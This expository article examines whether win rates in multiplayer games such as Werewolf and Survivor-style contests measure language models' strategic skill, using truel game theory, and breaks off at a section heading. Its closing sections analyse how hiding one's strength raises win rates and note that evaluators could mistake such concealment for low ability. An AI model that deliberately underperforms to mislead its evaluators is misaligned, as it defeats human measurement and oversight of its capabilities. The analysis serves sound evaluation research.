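# Win rates in multiplayer social deduction games as a measure of AI strategic capability

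## Social deduction games and how wins become a ranking

In a social deduction game, players talk and vote while trying to judge who is deceiving them. The best-known examples are Werewolf and Mafia, which are much the same game. The television contest *Survivor* is a looser example. Its players have no secret roles, but they form secret alliances and vote each other out. Researchers now have large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, play these games against one another, and rank the models by how often they win.

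Ranking players by wins roughly ranks them by strategic skill in a two-player game like chess, but it can be less accurate in social deduction games, where three or more players choose whom to attack. Rivals can combine against whoever looks strongest, so the best player may win less often than its skill warrants, and looking weak may be an advantage. How far players can exploit this depends on the rules.

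### One round of each game

Werewolf and Mafia are hidden-role team games. Brand (2026), in *How to Defeat a Mafia (of Size 1)*, describes the set-up as a small informed minority trying to take over an uninformed majority. On Kaggle Game Arena, a public platform where language models compete, Werewolf has eight players: two werewolves, a Seer, a Doctor and four ordinary villagers. The werewolves know each other's roles, while everyone else starts out knowing only their own.

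*Game Arena* (Doerschuk-Tiberi, Yan and colleagues, 2026) describes how a round works. At night, the Doctor picks one player to protect, but cannot pick itself or the same player two nights in a row. The Seer picks one player and learns its role. The werewolves then agree on a victim. In the morning, the moderator announces any death and reveals the dead player's role. The survivors debate, speaking in turn for at most two cycles, and then vote on whom to exile. The exiled player's role is also revealed, and nobody is exiled if the vote is tied. The villagers win once they have exiled both werewolves, and the werewolves win once they equal the other side in number.

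The outcome of a Werewolf game depends almost entirely on the debate. *Werewolf Arena* (2024), an early comparison of language models, includes two simple simulations of the game. When the players exchanged no information, the villagers won 1.2% of 100,000 games. When the Seer announced every werewolf it found and the villagers always believed it, the villagers won every game. In real play, their win rate falls somewhere between the two, because a werewolf can also claim to be the Seer.

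A player does not have to survive to win. In *Mafia*, Braverman, Etesami and Mossel (2008) define the game mathematically so that individuals are indifferent to their own death as long as their group wins. In Game Arena, each language model is likewise prompted to put the team's victory ahead of its own survival. A villager whom the werewolves kill on the first night, perhaps because it looked dangerous, therefore still wins if its team does.

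*Agent Island* (Murphy, 2026) describes a *Survivor*-style elimination game in which seven language models compete without teams, under anonymous names. Each round begins with private conversations, with each player in turn choosing a partner. Each player then tells the whole group why they should stay in the game. Next, the remaining players each vote privately against one rival. The player with the most votes leaves, and ties are broken at random. Finally, all the players, including those already eliminated, update their notes on the game. After five rounds, the two remaining players make a last pitch, and the five eliminated players choose the winner.

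Only one of the seven players wins. An aggressive player can survive the early votes, but every rival it removes becomes a juror at the end. Strong players are also easy to remove, because any four players who agree on a target can vote it out in the first round, and a removed player has no teammate who can win on its behalf.

### Why evaluators use games

A fixed set of test questions becomes less useful over time, because models come to answer nearly all of them correctly (saturation) and the questions leak into the text on which developers train new models (contamination). Games suffer less from both problems because the difficulty comes from the opponents, which improve along with the models. Murphy points out that a new model can always beat the current leader of a winner-take-all game, and that rivals who adapt leave no fixed answers to memorise. *TextArena* (Guertler, Cheng and colleagues,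 2025), which presents a collection of text games for language models, argues more generally for relative measures over absolute ones. A ranking has no ceiling as long as the models differ. Murphy allows that it could still saturate if all new models levelled off at about the same skill, since the leaders would then trade wins.

Evaluators also want to test abilities that question sets mostly miss. Kelly (2026) explains in *Advancing AI benchmarking with Game Arena* that Google DeepMind added Werewolf to the platform to test both how well a model detects manipulation and how well it manipulates, without real-world stakes. The same model has to seek the truth in some games and deceive in others. Werewolf also has a clear winner, so nobody has to judge the result. Human and AI judges of written answers apply uneven standards and tend to favour long or flattering answers, as Doerschuk-Tiberi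 and colleagues note.

The drawback is that a relative score depends on who else was playing.

### From wins to ratings

The simplest score is the win rate, the share of its games that a player or its team wins. It means little without a baseline. Seven evenly matched players in an elimination game each win about 14% of the time. In Werewolf, the baseline depends on the role and the details of the rules. When Doerschuk-Tiberi and colleagues had one language model play all eight seats, the villagers won 73.4% of games under standard rules and 56.7% under the more balanced rules that the platform adopted. A model that happened to play as a villager more often would therefore tend to have a higher win rate. Rating each role separately, called role-conditional rating, removes that luck.

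Win rates also ignore the strength of the opposition. The usual correction for two-player games is the Bradley–Terry model, which gives each player a positive skill number. If A has skill *a* and B has skill *b*, then

P(A beats B) = a / (a + b)

so a player with twice its opponent's skill number wins two games in three. Elo ratings, familiar from chess, put much the same idea on a logarithmic scale. In the common version a rating is 400 × log10(skill), up to a constant. If A's rating is *r* and B's is *s*, then

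P(A beats B) = 1 / (1 + 10^((s − r)/400))

and a lead of 400 points means odds of ten to one. The classic Elo method adjusts both ratings after each game, by more when the result is a surprise. A Bradley–Terry fit takes all the games together and finds the skill numbers that make the recorded results most probable.

*Schedule, Rank, Profile* (Plomecka, Yan and colleagues, 2026) rates 39 language models this way across ten Game Arena games. Gemini 4 Carbon leads with 424 points, 63 ahead of Gemini 4 Argon, which by the formula means winning about 59% of their games against each other. The ten games do not include Werewolf, and each contest has only two sides, so no third party can join an alliance against the leader.

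For larger games the standard extension is the Plackett–Luce model. A player's chance of winning equals its skill number divided by the sum of the skill numbers of everyone in the game:

P(A wins) = a / (a + b + c + …)

Each player's expected share of wins is their skill number divided by the sum of all the players' numbers. If A, B and C have skill numbers 6, 3 and 1, A should win 60% of their games, B 30% and C 10%. If C drops out, A should win 67% and B 33%. Either way, A should win twice as often as B. To predict a full order of finish, one applies the same rule to the remaining players after each place is filled. Murphy uses only the winner of each game and estimates a range of plausible skill numbers for each language model. Beating a strong field raises a model's number more than beating a weak one.

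Guertler and colleagues use TrueSkill, a rating system Microsoft built for online gaming, for their leaderboard. In *TrueSkill*, Herbrich, Minka and Graepel represent each player's skill as a bell curve, with the best estimate at its centre and the uncertainty as its width. They assume that a player's performance varies randomly around their skill from game to game, that a team's performance is the sum of its members' performances, and that the order of performances determines the order of finish. After each game, the system shifts and narrows the curves to fit the result. This lets it infer individual skills from team results, which Elo was not designed to do.

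### The fixed-skill assumption

All of these systems assume that a player's skill number does not depend on who else is in the game. In the Plackett–Luce model, this assumption is Luce's choice axiom, under which adding or removing a third player leaves the odds between the other two unchanged. The survey *Recent advances in the Bradley–Terry model* (Fang, Han et al., 2026) reports that critics often find this kind of condition too restrictive, but that statisticians frequently use it anyway because it keeps the mathematics manageable. *Pareto-Optimal Anytime Algorithms via Bayesian Racing* (Wurth et al., 2026), which ranks algorithms rather than game players, notes that how often one competitor rather than another comes out best can depend on what else is in the set, although the model assumes that it does not.

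Voting is an obvious way for that to go wrong. Suppose A, B and C again have skill numbers 6, 3 and 1, but in some games B and C recognise A as the main danger and vote it out first. B then beats C at their usual odds of three to one. The original prediction holds in the remaining games.

| Share of games in which B and C combine against A | A wins | B wins | C wins |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 60% | 30% | 10% |
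| 20% | 48% | 39% | 13% |
| 40% | 36% | 48% | 16% |
| 80% | 12% | 66% | 22% |

A is equally skilled in every row. When the alliance forms in 20% of games, A's lead over B shrinks. B overtakes A once the alliance forms in more than two games out of seven, and A drops to last place once the alliance forms in more than two out of three.

Fitting the Plackett–Luce model to the 40% row gives skill numbers in the ratio 36 to 48 to 16, which reproduce the win rates exactly but rank the players wrongly. The error would show only if the line-up changed, since A would still beat B two times in three when they played alone.

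These numbers are invented, and whether language models behave like B and C would have to be tested. There is already evidence that the assumption fails for reasons other than players ganging up on the strongest. Murphy found that eliminated models tended to favour finalists from their own developer, so a finalist's chances depended partly on who was voting. Murphy acknowledges that such effects are "not negligible", although the scoring leaves them out.

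A related difficulty is that TrueSkill rates a team by adding up its members' skills. When Herbrich and colleagues tested it on the video game *Halo 2*, it predicted results better than Elo in eight-player free-for-alls (30.8% of predictions wrong, against 32.1%) but slightly worse in four-against-four games (35.2% against 34.9%). They also found it worse than Elo at identifying even matches in the four-against-four games, and suspected that teammates' skills did not simply add up. *The Evaluation of Rating Systems in Online Free-for-All Games* (2020) also faults TrueSkill for ignoring how teammates affect one another. Adding up skills looks like an especially rough approximation in Werewolf, where a Seer's usefulness depends on how willing the villagers are to believe it.

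### What a ranking might measure

The most modest reading of a ranking is that it measures success against a particular pool of opponents under particular rules. Alliances don't undermine this reading, because if rivals keep voting player A out, A does win less often against them. Plomecka and colleagues describe their own ratings as conditional on the models and games included.

*Werewolf Arena* warns that win rates do not explain the skills behind them, such as deduction and deception. In its results, Gemini 1.5 Pro beat GPT-4 in a ten-game match and did especially well as a villager, but GPT-4 looked better as the Seer over the tournament. When GPT-4's Seers disclosed a player's role, they had correctly found a werewolf 75% of the time, against 61% for Gemini's, and the villagers acted on those correct accusations more often (67% against 55%). The percentages are unreliable because there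 were so few games, but they show that a model can be better at one part of the game and still lose.

The most ambitious reading of a ranking is that it measures strategic capability, meaning how well a model can plan, infer, persuade and deceive, and not just how often it beats a given set of opponents. That reading depends on construct validity, which is the extent to which a score is a good proxy for what it is supposed to measure. *Measuring what Matters* (2025), a review of 445 conference articles, warns that weak links between a task and what it is meant to measure lead to poorly supported claims when they go unnoticed. According to *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (2026), researchers often report benchmark results as if they were the same as general capability.

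Even in two-player games, where alliances play no part, results give reason for caution about using win rates to measure strategic capability. Doerschuk-Tiberi and colleagues found clear rankings within each game that did not carry over to the others. Gemini 3 Pro Preview came first in both chess and Werewolf but lost money at poker, where it finished eighth of ten. Plomecka and colleagues found that Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol at one point had almost identical overall ratings, but Opus was stronger at most of the board games and Sol at poker and bargaining.

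### The claim in two forms

The suspicion about multiplayer games has a strong form, that the best player wins least, and a weak form, that win rates shrink or reorder the true differences in skill. In the table above, the 80% row shows the strong form, while the 20% and 40% rows show only the weak one. The strong form is at least possible in theory. The classic demonstration is the truel, a duel among three players who each have a fixed chance of hitting the target they choose.

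A leaderboard on which the most capable model also wins most often refutes the strong form for that game and that pool. It leaves the weak form open, because a model can rank first while its win rate understates its lead, as A does in the 20% row. Testing the weak form requires either a measure of skill that does not come from the win record or enough different line-ups to see whether A's odds against B change depending on the other players.

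## Three-player duels: why the best player can win least often

In a truel, or three-player duel, a player who is hit drops out, and the last one left wins. Each player has a fixed chance of hitting a chosen target, called its accuracy, and everyone knows all three accuracies. Players A, B and C are ordered from best shot to worst, with accuracies *a*, *b* and *c*. They make no pacts and have no hidden information, so their only decision is whom to shoot.

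### From puzzle to game theory

Versions of the problem appeared in puzzle books by the 1930s. Mathematicians usually trace it to Kinnaird's *Encyclopedia of Puzzles and Pastimes* (1946), in which the players fire in a fixed rotation. Ferguson explains in *Choice of Weapons for the Truel* that, because of Kinnaird's puzzle, the contestants customarily shoot at each other's balloons. Larson restated the puzzle in the *American Mathematical Monthly* in 1948, and Moser's solution showed that the worst shot can easily have the best chance of winning. In 1954 the economist Martin Shubik proposed a version in which the players draw lots before every shot, under the title "Does the fittest necessarily survive?" He later coined the word "truel".

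In the 1970s D. Marc Kilgour worked out the Nash equilibria of several versions of the three-player duel. In a Nash equilibrium, no player can do better by changing only its own strategy. Kilgour and Steven Brams surveyed the subject in 1997.

Versions of the truel differ mainly in who fires when. In a random truel, a lottery among the survivors decides who takes each shot. In a sequential truel, the players take turns in a fixed order. In a simultaneous truel, all fire at once, so sometimes nobody survives. The rules may also limit ammunition or let a player pass by shooting into the air, which can be the best move. For example, if three players who never miss fire in a fixed order with one bullet each, the first should shoot into the air. It then poses no threat, so the other two fight each other and it survives.

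Kilgour and Brams concluded that "optimal play can be very sensitive to slight changes in the rules" (quoted in *Truel in the Sun*, 2020). But they counted "the weakness of being the best marksman" among the findings that hold across many versions.

### The random truel, step by step

Let the accuracies be 0.8, 0.6 and 0.4. It helps to start with the duels, since every truel ends in one. A miss leaves things as they were, so all that matters is who scores the next hit. In a duel between A and B, each is equally likely to take the next shot, so the next hit is A's with probability

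P(A beats B) = a / (a + b)

This is the Bradley–Terry formula with accuracy as the skill number. A beats B 57.1% of the time and C 66.7%, and B beats C 60%.

With all three in the game, each player has to choose a target. The choice matters only if the shot hits, because a hit decides which rival the shooter faces in the final duel. Each player should therefore aim at the rival it would less like to face. A and B would both rather face C, so they aim at each other. C has a 40% chance of winning a duel against B and only 33.3% against A, so it also aims at A, and nobody aims at C.

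The accuracies add up to 1.8, so the first hit is A's with probability 0.8/1.8, or 4/9. It is B's with probability 3/9 and C's with probability 2/9. If A scores it, B drops out and A has a 2/3 chance against C. If B or C scores it, which happens 5/9 of the time, A drops out and B has a 3/5 chance against C. Therefore:

P(A wins) = 4/9 × 2/3 = 8/27 = 0.296

P(B wins) = 5/9 × 3/5 = 1/3 = 0.333

P(C wins) = 4/9 × 1/3 + 5/9 × 2/5 = 10/27 = 0.370

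Here, the more accurate a player is, the less likely they are to win, even though A would beat either of the others in a two-player duel. This is the strong form of the claim about multiplayer games, and it results only from the players choosing their targets sensibly.

The same steps give a formula for any three accuracies, as Archetti (2011), in *Survival of the Weakest in N-Person Duels and the Maintenance of Variation*, sets out for an audience of biologists. If *s* stands for the sum of the three accuracies, then

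P(A wins) = (a/s) × a/(a + c)

P(B wins) = b/s

P(C wins) = (a/s) × c/(a + c) + c/s

Passing doesn't help C in this version. If C hits A, it wins the resulting duel with B 40% of the time, compared with a 37% chance of winning while all three players remain. Hitting A improves C's chances whatever the players' accuracies, as long as A is a better shot than B.

### How much depends on the choice of target

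A's result depends heavily on whom the others shoot at. Amengual and Toral, in *Truels, or the survival of the weakest*, calculated the outcome for every combination of targets when the accuracies are 1, 0.8 and 0.5. These are the four cases in which A aims at B, as it should:

| Who aims at A | A wins | B wins | C wins |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | 62.8% | 15.5% | 21.7% |
| C only | 48.3% | 28.8% | 22.9% |
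| B only | 43.5% | 21.4% | 35.1% |
| Both | 29.0% | 34.8% | 36.2% |

A is a perfect shot in every row, but its win rate ranges from 29% to 63%.

The bottom row is the only Nash equilibrium, because each player does best to aim at the stronger of its two rivals, whatever the other two do. If C switches its aim from B to A, its chance of winning rises by only about one percentage point, while A's falls by more than 14. B gains more from aiming at A, about six points.

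So the reversal relies on C acting on a very small gain. If C instead aimed at whichever rival had annoyed it most, its chance of winning would barely fall, and A's could rise a lot.

### Blind fire and the Plackett–Luce model

Amengual and Toral note that if each player instead tosses a coin to decide which rival to shoot at, the players' chances of winning are proportional to their accuracy, which can be shown with a short proof.

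A can win by either of two routes. It can face B in the final duel, after C drops out, or it can face C, after B drops out. For C to drop out first, A or B must score the first hit and the coin must have picked C. That happens with probability ½(a + b)/(a + b + c). A then beats B with probability a/(a + b). When the two are multiplied, the (a + b) cancels:

½ × (a + b)/(a + b + c) × a/(a + b) = ½ × a/(a + b + c)

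The route through a duel with C gives the same answer for the same reason. The two add up to

P(A wins) = a / (a + b + c)

which is the Plackett–Luce formula, again with accuracy as the skill number. The argument extends to any number of players who choose their targets at random, because each possible first loser contributes an equal share to A's chance. Under blind fire, then, a ranking by wins is exactly right. A's odds against C are the same whoever else is playing.

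With accuracies of 0.8, 0.6 and 0.4, blind fire gives win chances of 44.4%, 33.3% and 22.2%. Aimed fire gives 29.6%, 33.3% and 37.0%. B's chance is the same in both cases, and the formulas show this holds for any accuracies. Aiming moves wins from the best player to the worst, in this case 14.8 percentage points.

An evaluator who saw only the results of the aimed truels, and fitted the Plackett–Luce model to them, would get skill numbers in the ratio 8 to 9 to 10. As in the earlier voting example, the fit is exact until the line-up changes, here to two players meeting alone:

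| Duel | Prediction from three-way results | True chance |
|---|---|---|
| A beats B | 47.1% | 57.1% |
| A beats C | 44.4% | 66.7% |
| B beats C | 47.4% | 60.0% |

The model predicts the wrong favourite in all three duels. More truels of the same kind would only make the evaluator more certain of the wrong numbers.

Real players would presumably fall somewhere between blind fire and perfect aim. Archetti has a version that covers the ground in between, in which a fraction ϑ of the hits land on the other rival instead of the intended one. A's chance becomes

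P(A wins) = a(a + 2cϑ) / ((a + b + c)(a + c))

which gives the aimed result when ϑ is 0 and the blind result when it is ½. Archetti was thinking of collateral damage, but the arithmetic is the same for players who mean to shoot the stronger rival and sometimes pick the wrong one.

With accuracies of 0.8, 0.6 and 0.4, all three players win equally often when ϑ is one-eighth. If more than one hit in eight goes to the wrong rival, the more accurate players win more often again. The ranking therefore reverses completely only when targeting is fairly reliable, at least with skill gaps this wide. Even above one-eighth, A's win rate is still too low until ϑ reaches a half.

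### When the strongest player still wins most

The formulas also show when A remains the favourite. A wins more often than C if a² exceeds c(2a + c). Rearranging that gives (a − c)² > 2c², or

a > (1 + √2)c

so A has to be about 2.41 times as accurate as C. A wins more often than B if

a² > b(a + c)

and A comes first when both conditions hold. The absolute accuracies don't matter, only their ratios. Three poor shots with accuracies of 0.08, 0.06 and 0.04 would have the same win chances as players who are ten times as accurate, although their games would last longer.

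Accuracies of 0.8, 0.5 and 0.3 meet both conditions, though they only narrowly meet the first. A wins 36.4% of the time, B 31.3% and C 32.4%. The best player still wins most often, so the strong form of the claim fails. The weak form holds, because blind fire would have given A 50%, B 31.3% and C 18.8%. Compared with blind fire, A's lead over C shrinks from 31 percentage points to four, and C overtakes B, even though B would win 62.5% of duels between the two.

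The distortion is worst when the players are almost equally good. Ferguson points out that as the three accuracies approach each other, the win chances of A, B and C approach 1/6, 1/3 and 1/2. With accuracies of 0.80, 0.79 and 0.78, A wins about 17% of the time and C about 50%, although the two would be nearly even in a duel. In this limit, A stays in last place for any ϑ below one-half, so the players need to choose targets only slightly better than chance. But the example assumes that they can tell an accuracy of 0.80 from one of 0.79. Real players that close in skill would probably be guessing, and pure guessing brings back the Plackett–Luce result.

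If the three accuracies are drawn at random between 0 and 1, then under the formulas A is the most likely winner in about 52% of trios and the least likely in about 28%. Averaged over all such trios, the best shot wins 42% of the time, the middle one 32% and the worst 26%. Under blind fire, the averages would be 52%, 32% and 15%.

*A Markov chain analysis of truels* (Amengual and Toral, 2005) reached a compatible result for a large competition made up of random truels. Players with perfect accuracy were the most successful. Playing many different trios thus restores the best player to first place, because that player often meets much weaker rivals, but it doesn't restore the size of the lead.

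### Changing what a shot does

Archetti objects that the basic truel is unrealistic as a model of animal fights, since attacking a strong opponent is no riskier than attacking a weak one. Archetti's version with retaliation lets the target fire back at once, so both players may fall. With accuracies of 0.8, 0.6 and 0.4, A still has the lowest win rate, at 19.0%, compared with 19.6% for B and 39.9% for C. In the remaining games nobody survives. A and B mostly fight each other, and with retaliation they do each other more damage.

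Strong players do much better in Amengual and Toral's persuasion version, where each player holds a different opinion and tries to convert the others. A player's accuracy is the chance that an attempt succeeds, and the game ends when all three agree. Each player still does best by targeting the strongest rival, but the strongest player's opinion is the most likely to win for nearly all combinations of accuracies. With accuracies of 1, 0.8 and 0.5, the players' opinions win 39%, 38% and 23% of the time, respectively.

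The difference is that nobody leaves the game. Once A has converted B, two players are spreading A's opinion and only one opposes them. In the ordinary truel, A gains no ally by hitting B, and C can still shoot at A. Much of the strongest player's disadvantage therefore seems to come from elimination.

### Taking turns, and missing on purpose

In a sequential truel, the order of fire matters as well as accuracy, and passing can be the best move. The usual example is a puzzle in Carter (1997), where the players have accuracies of 1/3, 2/3 and 1. The worst shot, C, fires first, then the middle one, then the player who never misses, and they repeat this order until one remains.

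If C deliberately misses, B has to shoot at A, because A would otherwise shoot B on the next turn.

If B hits, which happens 2/3 of the time, C faces B and shoots first. C wins that duel with some probability *r*. C wins at once with probability 1/3. If both players miss, which has probability 2/3 × 1/3 = 2/9, the duel starts over. So *r* = 1/3 + (2/9)*r*, which gives *r* = 3/7.

If B misses, A eliminates B. C then has one shot at A, with a 1/3 chance of hitting, and loses if it misses.

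P(C wins) = 2/3 × 3/7 + 1/3 × 1/3 = 25/63 = 0.397

P(B wins) = 2/3 × 4/7 = 8/21 = 0.381

P(A wins) = 1/3 × 2/3 = 2/9 = 0.222

A, the perfect shot, again wins least often. C does best by letting the other two fight and then shooting first at the survivor. Aiming at A would give C a win rate of 59/189, or 31.2%, because a hit would give B the first shot in the duel that followed. Aiming at B would lower C's win rate to 26.5%, because if C hit B, A would then eliminate C.

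Ferguson also analyzes a fixed rotation with the familiar accuracies of 0.8, 0.6 and 0.4 for A, B and C. C does not shoot until A or B is out, and a lottery decides which of those two starts. C wins 48.3% of the time, A 33.2% and B 18.5%. Both C and A do better than in the random truel, but B does worse because it has to beat A and then face C, who shoots first.

Ferguson describes the worst shot as always firing into the ground, which goes slightly too far. With the order C, B, A, the condition that Amengual and Toral give, following Kilgour, makes shooting at A the better choice for C when

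a²(1 − b)²(1 − c) > b²c + ab(1 − bc)

The weakest player, C, can sit out a fight between two stronger players, A and B, but does better by shooting at A if B is too weak to deal with A alone. For example, if A never misses, B hits 20% of the time and C hits 10%, C wins 16.5% of the time by shooting at A and 15.1% by passing.

Dorraki, Allison and Abbott (2019), in *Truels and strategies for survival*, mapped the effect by simulating the sequential truel a million times for each combination of accuracies. The strongest player was a perfect shot, and the weakest went first. The weakest player was the most likely winner across a much larger range of accuracies when it passed than when it aimed at the strongest. When it chose its target at random while the other two kept aiming well, it was the most likely winner in only a narrow range. The advantage of being weak therefore depends partly on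 the weak player's own choices.

Taking turns also changes who does well in the long run. Amengual and Toral found that in a league of every possible trio, with the worst shot always firing first, players with an accuracy of about 0.55 were the most successful. Under these rules, the reversal partly persists when results are averaged over opponents, whereas in the random truel it disappears.

Simultaneous fire can be even harsher on the stronger players. Suppose players A, B and C, with accuracies of 0.8, 0.6 and 0.4, all shoot at once, each aiming at their strongest rival. A and B are both eliminated in the first round 61% of the time, in which case C wins without being shot at. Overall, C wins 69% of the games, A 11% and B 8%, and the rest end with no survivor. These targets are not quite an equilibrium, because B would do very slightly better by aiming at C.

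### An equilibrium that favours the strongest

All the results so far assume that a player's choice depends only on who remains and whose turn it is. If players can also respond to what happened earlier, and can randomise, the sequential truel may have other equilibria. In at least one of them, the strongest player survives most often.

Suppose A never misses, B hits 90% of the time and C hits 80% of the time. They fire in the order B, A, C, and if all three pass in a row, the game ends with no winner. In the ordinary equilibrium, B shoots at A immediately. C wins 81.5% of games, B 16.5% and A 2.0%.

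In the other equilibrium, B passes and then A passes. C has to shoot, because a third pass would leave everyone with nothing. It aims at A 18% of the time and at B 82%. If C hits B, A shoots C and wins, but if C hits A, B gets the first shot at C.

C has a reason to aim at B, even though hitting B means certain defeat for C, because a miss can lead B to shoot at A. If C shoots at B and misses, B shoots at A about 45% of the time on its next turn, whereas B passes again if C shot at A and missed. C benefits greatly from a fight between the other two. The percentages make A and B equally attractive targets for C, and also leave B indifferent between passing and shooting at A on its opening turn. A wins 75.3% of the games, B 16.5% and C 8.2%.

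A's win rate has risen from 2% to 75% with no change in anyone's accuracy or in the order of fire. So rational players need not always turn on the strongest. The two strong players can cooperate tacitly and force the weak one to take the first risk.

The alternative equilibrium looks more like a proof that the usual result has exceptions than a likely description of play. The ordinary equilibrium still exists for the same accuracies, and in it each player only has to shoot the rival it would least like to face. In the alternative, players must randomise exactly, remember who shot at whom, and trust the other strong player to hold its fire. B has little reason to prefer the alternative, since B wins 16.5% of the time in both. The known construction also requires A to be a perfect or nearly perfect shot, and works only for some firing orders.

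### More than three players

With four players, shooting the strongest rival is no longer the best strategy for everyone. Archetti considers a random truel with a fourth player, D, and accuracies of 1, 0.9, 0.8 and 0.7. Each player should now aim at the rival whose elimination leaves it in the best position among the remaining three. When accuracies are this close, the weakest of the three is usually in the best position.

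C, for example, should shoot D. That would make C the weakest of three, with a 46% chance of winning, whereas removing A would leave it in the middle with 33%. B can't become the weakest, so it shoots C to stay in the middle. A will be the strongest whoever it removes, and does best to shoot B. Only D, already the weakest, shoots A. Archetti's general rule is that each player shoots the one ranked just below them, except the weakest, who shoots the strongest.

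The table compares this with two simpler ways of choosing targets.

| How players choose targets | A wins | B wins | C wins | D wins |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| At random | 29.4% | 26.5% | 23.5% | 20.6% |
| To maximise their own chances | 17.8% | 21.3% | 27.1% | 33.8% |
| Always the strongest rival | 6.9% | 14.9% | 32.9% | 45.2% |

Even with careful targeting, the ranking is completely reversed, but A suffers much less than it would if everyone automatically attacked the strongest player. Only one player shoots at A in the opening phase, and most of the danger comes later, when three players remain and the incentives of a truel apply.

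Amengual and Toral simulated random contests with up to 50 players whose accuracies were spread evenly between 0 and 1. With four players, the most successful accuracy had already fallen to about 0.4, and the best shots tended to be eliminated first. As the group grew, the winners' accuracies clustered closer to zero. Everyone in these simulations always shot at the strongest rival, so in a game of 50 the best player was the target of all 49 others. Archetti's analysis suggests that self-interested players would often aim elsewhere, so the simulations probably overstate how badly strong players would fare against rational opponents. They may still be a fair guide to play against opponents who follow a simple rule.

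Fixed turns complicate the choice of target in similar ways. *Static Nuel Games with Terminal Payoff* (Mastrakoulis and Kehagias, 2024) studies sequential contests among any number of players who must shoot on every turn. Mastrakoulis and Kehagias prove that such a contest always has an equilibrium in which each player's choice depends only on who is left and whose turn it is. In one of their four-player examples, a player does best to shoot its weakest rival. They also find cases in which a player would win more often if it were a worse shot.

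## When hiding strength pays, and which games reward it

If a player can win more often by being a worse shot, it should do better still by only seeming to be one, because it keeps its real accuracy for the final duel. A player can't do this in the ordinary truel, where everyone knows all three accuracies, but it could if the players had to judge one another by appearances.

### A disguise in the random truel

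Suppose again that A, B and C have accuracies of 0.8, 0.6 and 0.4, and that a lottery picks the shooter each time. When everyone knows these accuracies, B and C both aim at A, and A wins 29.6% of the time.

Now suppose A passes for the worst shot of the three. B and C each see the other as the more dangerous rival, so they fire at each other. A still aims at B, because it would rather meet C in the final duel, and with nobody aiming at A, it is certain to get there. A scores the first hit with probability 4/9 and then faces C, which it beats 2/3 of the time. B scores it with probability 3/9, which leaves A facing B, and A wins that duel 4/7 of the time. C scores it with probability 2/9, and A again faces C. Therefore:

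P(A wins) = 4/9 × 2/3 + 3/9 × 4/7 + 2/9 × 2/3 = 40/63 = 0.635

The disguise more than doubles A's win rate. B's falls from 33.3% to 14.3%, and C's from 37.0% to 22.2%.

A still benefits from hiding only part of its skill. If the others think A shoots better than C but worse than B, then C aims at B while B still aims at A, and A wins 44.4% of the time.

A's own shooting doesn't give it away in time, because the first hit ends the stage in which anyone has a choice of target. In a longer game with more players, it might. So consider a stricter version, in which A has to waste every shot until only two players remain. B now scores the first hit with probability 0.6 and C with probability 0.4:

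P(A wins) = 0.6 × 4/7 + 0.4 × 2/3 = 64/105 = 0.610

Wasting its shots lowers A's win rate by only 2.5 percentage points, since B and C get rid of each other anyway. An observer who watched only the three-way stage would see no hits from A and might reasonably conclude that it couldn't shoot. A is deceiving its rivals in order to win, which isn't sandbagging, but an evaluator could easily draw the same wrong conclusion they do.

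The strict version is also risky. If neither rival believes the disguise, both fire at A, which isn't firing back, so A never wins. A player that has to commit in advance should therefore waste its shots only if it expects to fool both rivals more than about 49% of the time. A player that can keep shooting normally loses nothing if the disguise fails.

### Choosing a weaker weapon

Ferguson considers players who can openly choose to be weak, rather than disguise themselves to look weak. The three players pick their accuracies in turn, each knowing the earlier choices, and no two may pick the same accuracy. They then play a random truel with the accuracies they picked.

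The last player's decision shows when a weaker weapon is worth having. Suppose the other two have picked 1 and some lower accuracy *x*. The last player can go just below *x*, so that nobody shoots at it until the final duel, or just below 1, so that it is in the middle. Its win chances are about

x(2 + x) / ((1 + x)(1 + 2x)) if it goes just below *x*

1 / (2 + x) if it goes just below 1

If the others hold 1 and *x*, the last player does better with a weapon below *x* only if *x* is more than about 0.47. When *x* is 0.8, the last player wins 47.9% of the time with the weakest weapon and 35.7% with the middle one. When *x* is 0.3, those figures are 33.2% and 43.5%. The weakest player always reaches the final duel, but is unlikely to win it with a very poor weapon.

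When all three choose well, the first picks 0.5, the second picks 1 and the third goes just below 0.5. They win about 1/4, 1/3 and 5/12 of the time. The first player avoids anything higher than 0.5 because the second would then go just below it and the third just below that, leaving the first as the best shot, with about a 1/6 chance of winning.

When players shoot in a fixed rotation, the one with a perfect weapon does best. In Ferguson's version, the least accurate player shoots first and the most accurate shoots last. Under this rule, the players choose accuracies of about 0.20, 0.47 and 1, in that order. The last player wins 42% of the time, compared with 27% for the first and 30% for the second, because the last player has to survive only one shot from each rival and both rivals have chosen inaccurate weapons.

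Openly becoming weaker helps a player less than looking weak while staying strong. If A, in the original example, lowered its accuracy from 0.8 to 0.39, it would become the weakest player and its win rate would rise from 29.6% to 45.3%. If it only looked weak and kept its accuracy of 0.8, it would win 63.5% of the time.

### When every strong player hides

The disguise works because B and C take a poor showing as a sign of a poor player. The more often strong players hide, the less reason they have to do so. Suppose half of all players are strong. If none of them hides, every player that looks weak is weak. If half of the strong players hide successfully, one in three of the players that look weak is strong. If all of them do, the proportion is one in two, the same as among all players, so a rival learns nothing from seeing a player look weak.

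Rivals then have little information for choosing a target. Dorraki and colleagues say one reason a player might shoot at random is that it doesn't know how accurate the others are. If everyone shoots at random, each player's chance of winning is again proportional to its accuracy, as Amengual and Toral noted. A then wins 44.4% of the time, more than when everyone knew the accuracies but less than when only A was disguised.

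If all players hid their strength equally well, and did so without playing any worse, a ranking by wins would still be accurate. When players differ in how well they hide it, a leaderboard overrates a strong player whom rivals take for a weak one and underrates an equally strong player whom they recognise as strong.

C loses out when everybody hides their strength, because it no longer benefits from being harmless. It can't prove that it is the weakest, since a good shot can also miss on purpose. A strong player could prove its skill by hitting, but it has no reason to, because a player that shows its strength still draws fire.

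Economists have found similar incentives in contests without shooting. *Repeated Contests with Asymmetric Information* (Münster, 2009) shows that able contestants sometimes make little effort in an early round so that their opponents will think them weak. *Two-Stage Contests with Private Information* (Kubitz, 2023) finds that able contestants would like to look weak and less able ones would like to look strong. The result is partial pooling, in which some contestants of different ability produce the same first-round output, so opponents can't tell them apart. Opponents can still learn something, since a higher output never lowers their estimate of a contestant's ability.

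Showing strength can sometimes help a player. *Showing Off or Laying Low?* (Denter, Morgan and Sisak) studies a newcomer of unknown talent who faces an established rival and can spend resources to reveal that talent before they compete. The newcomer does so only when far superior, presumably because the rival then gives up. This makes sense against a single opponent, but two or more might respond to the same display by joining forces against the newcomer.

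### What makes a disguise hard to keep up

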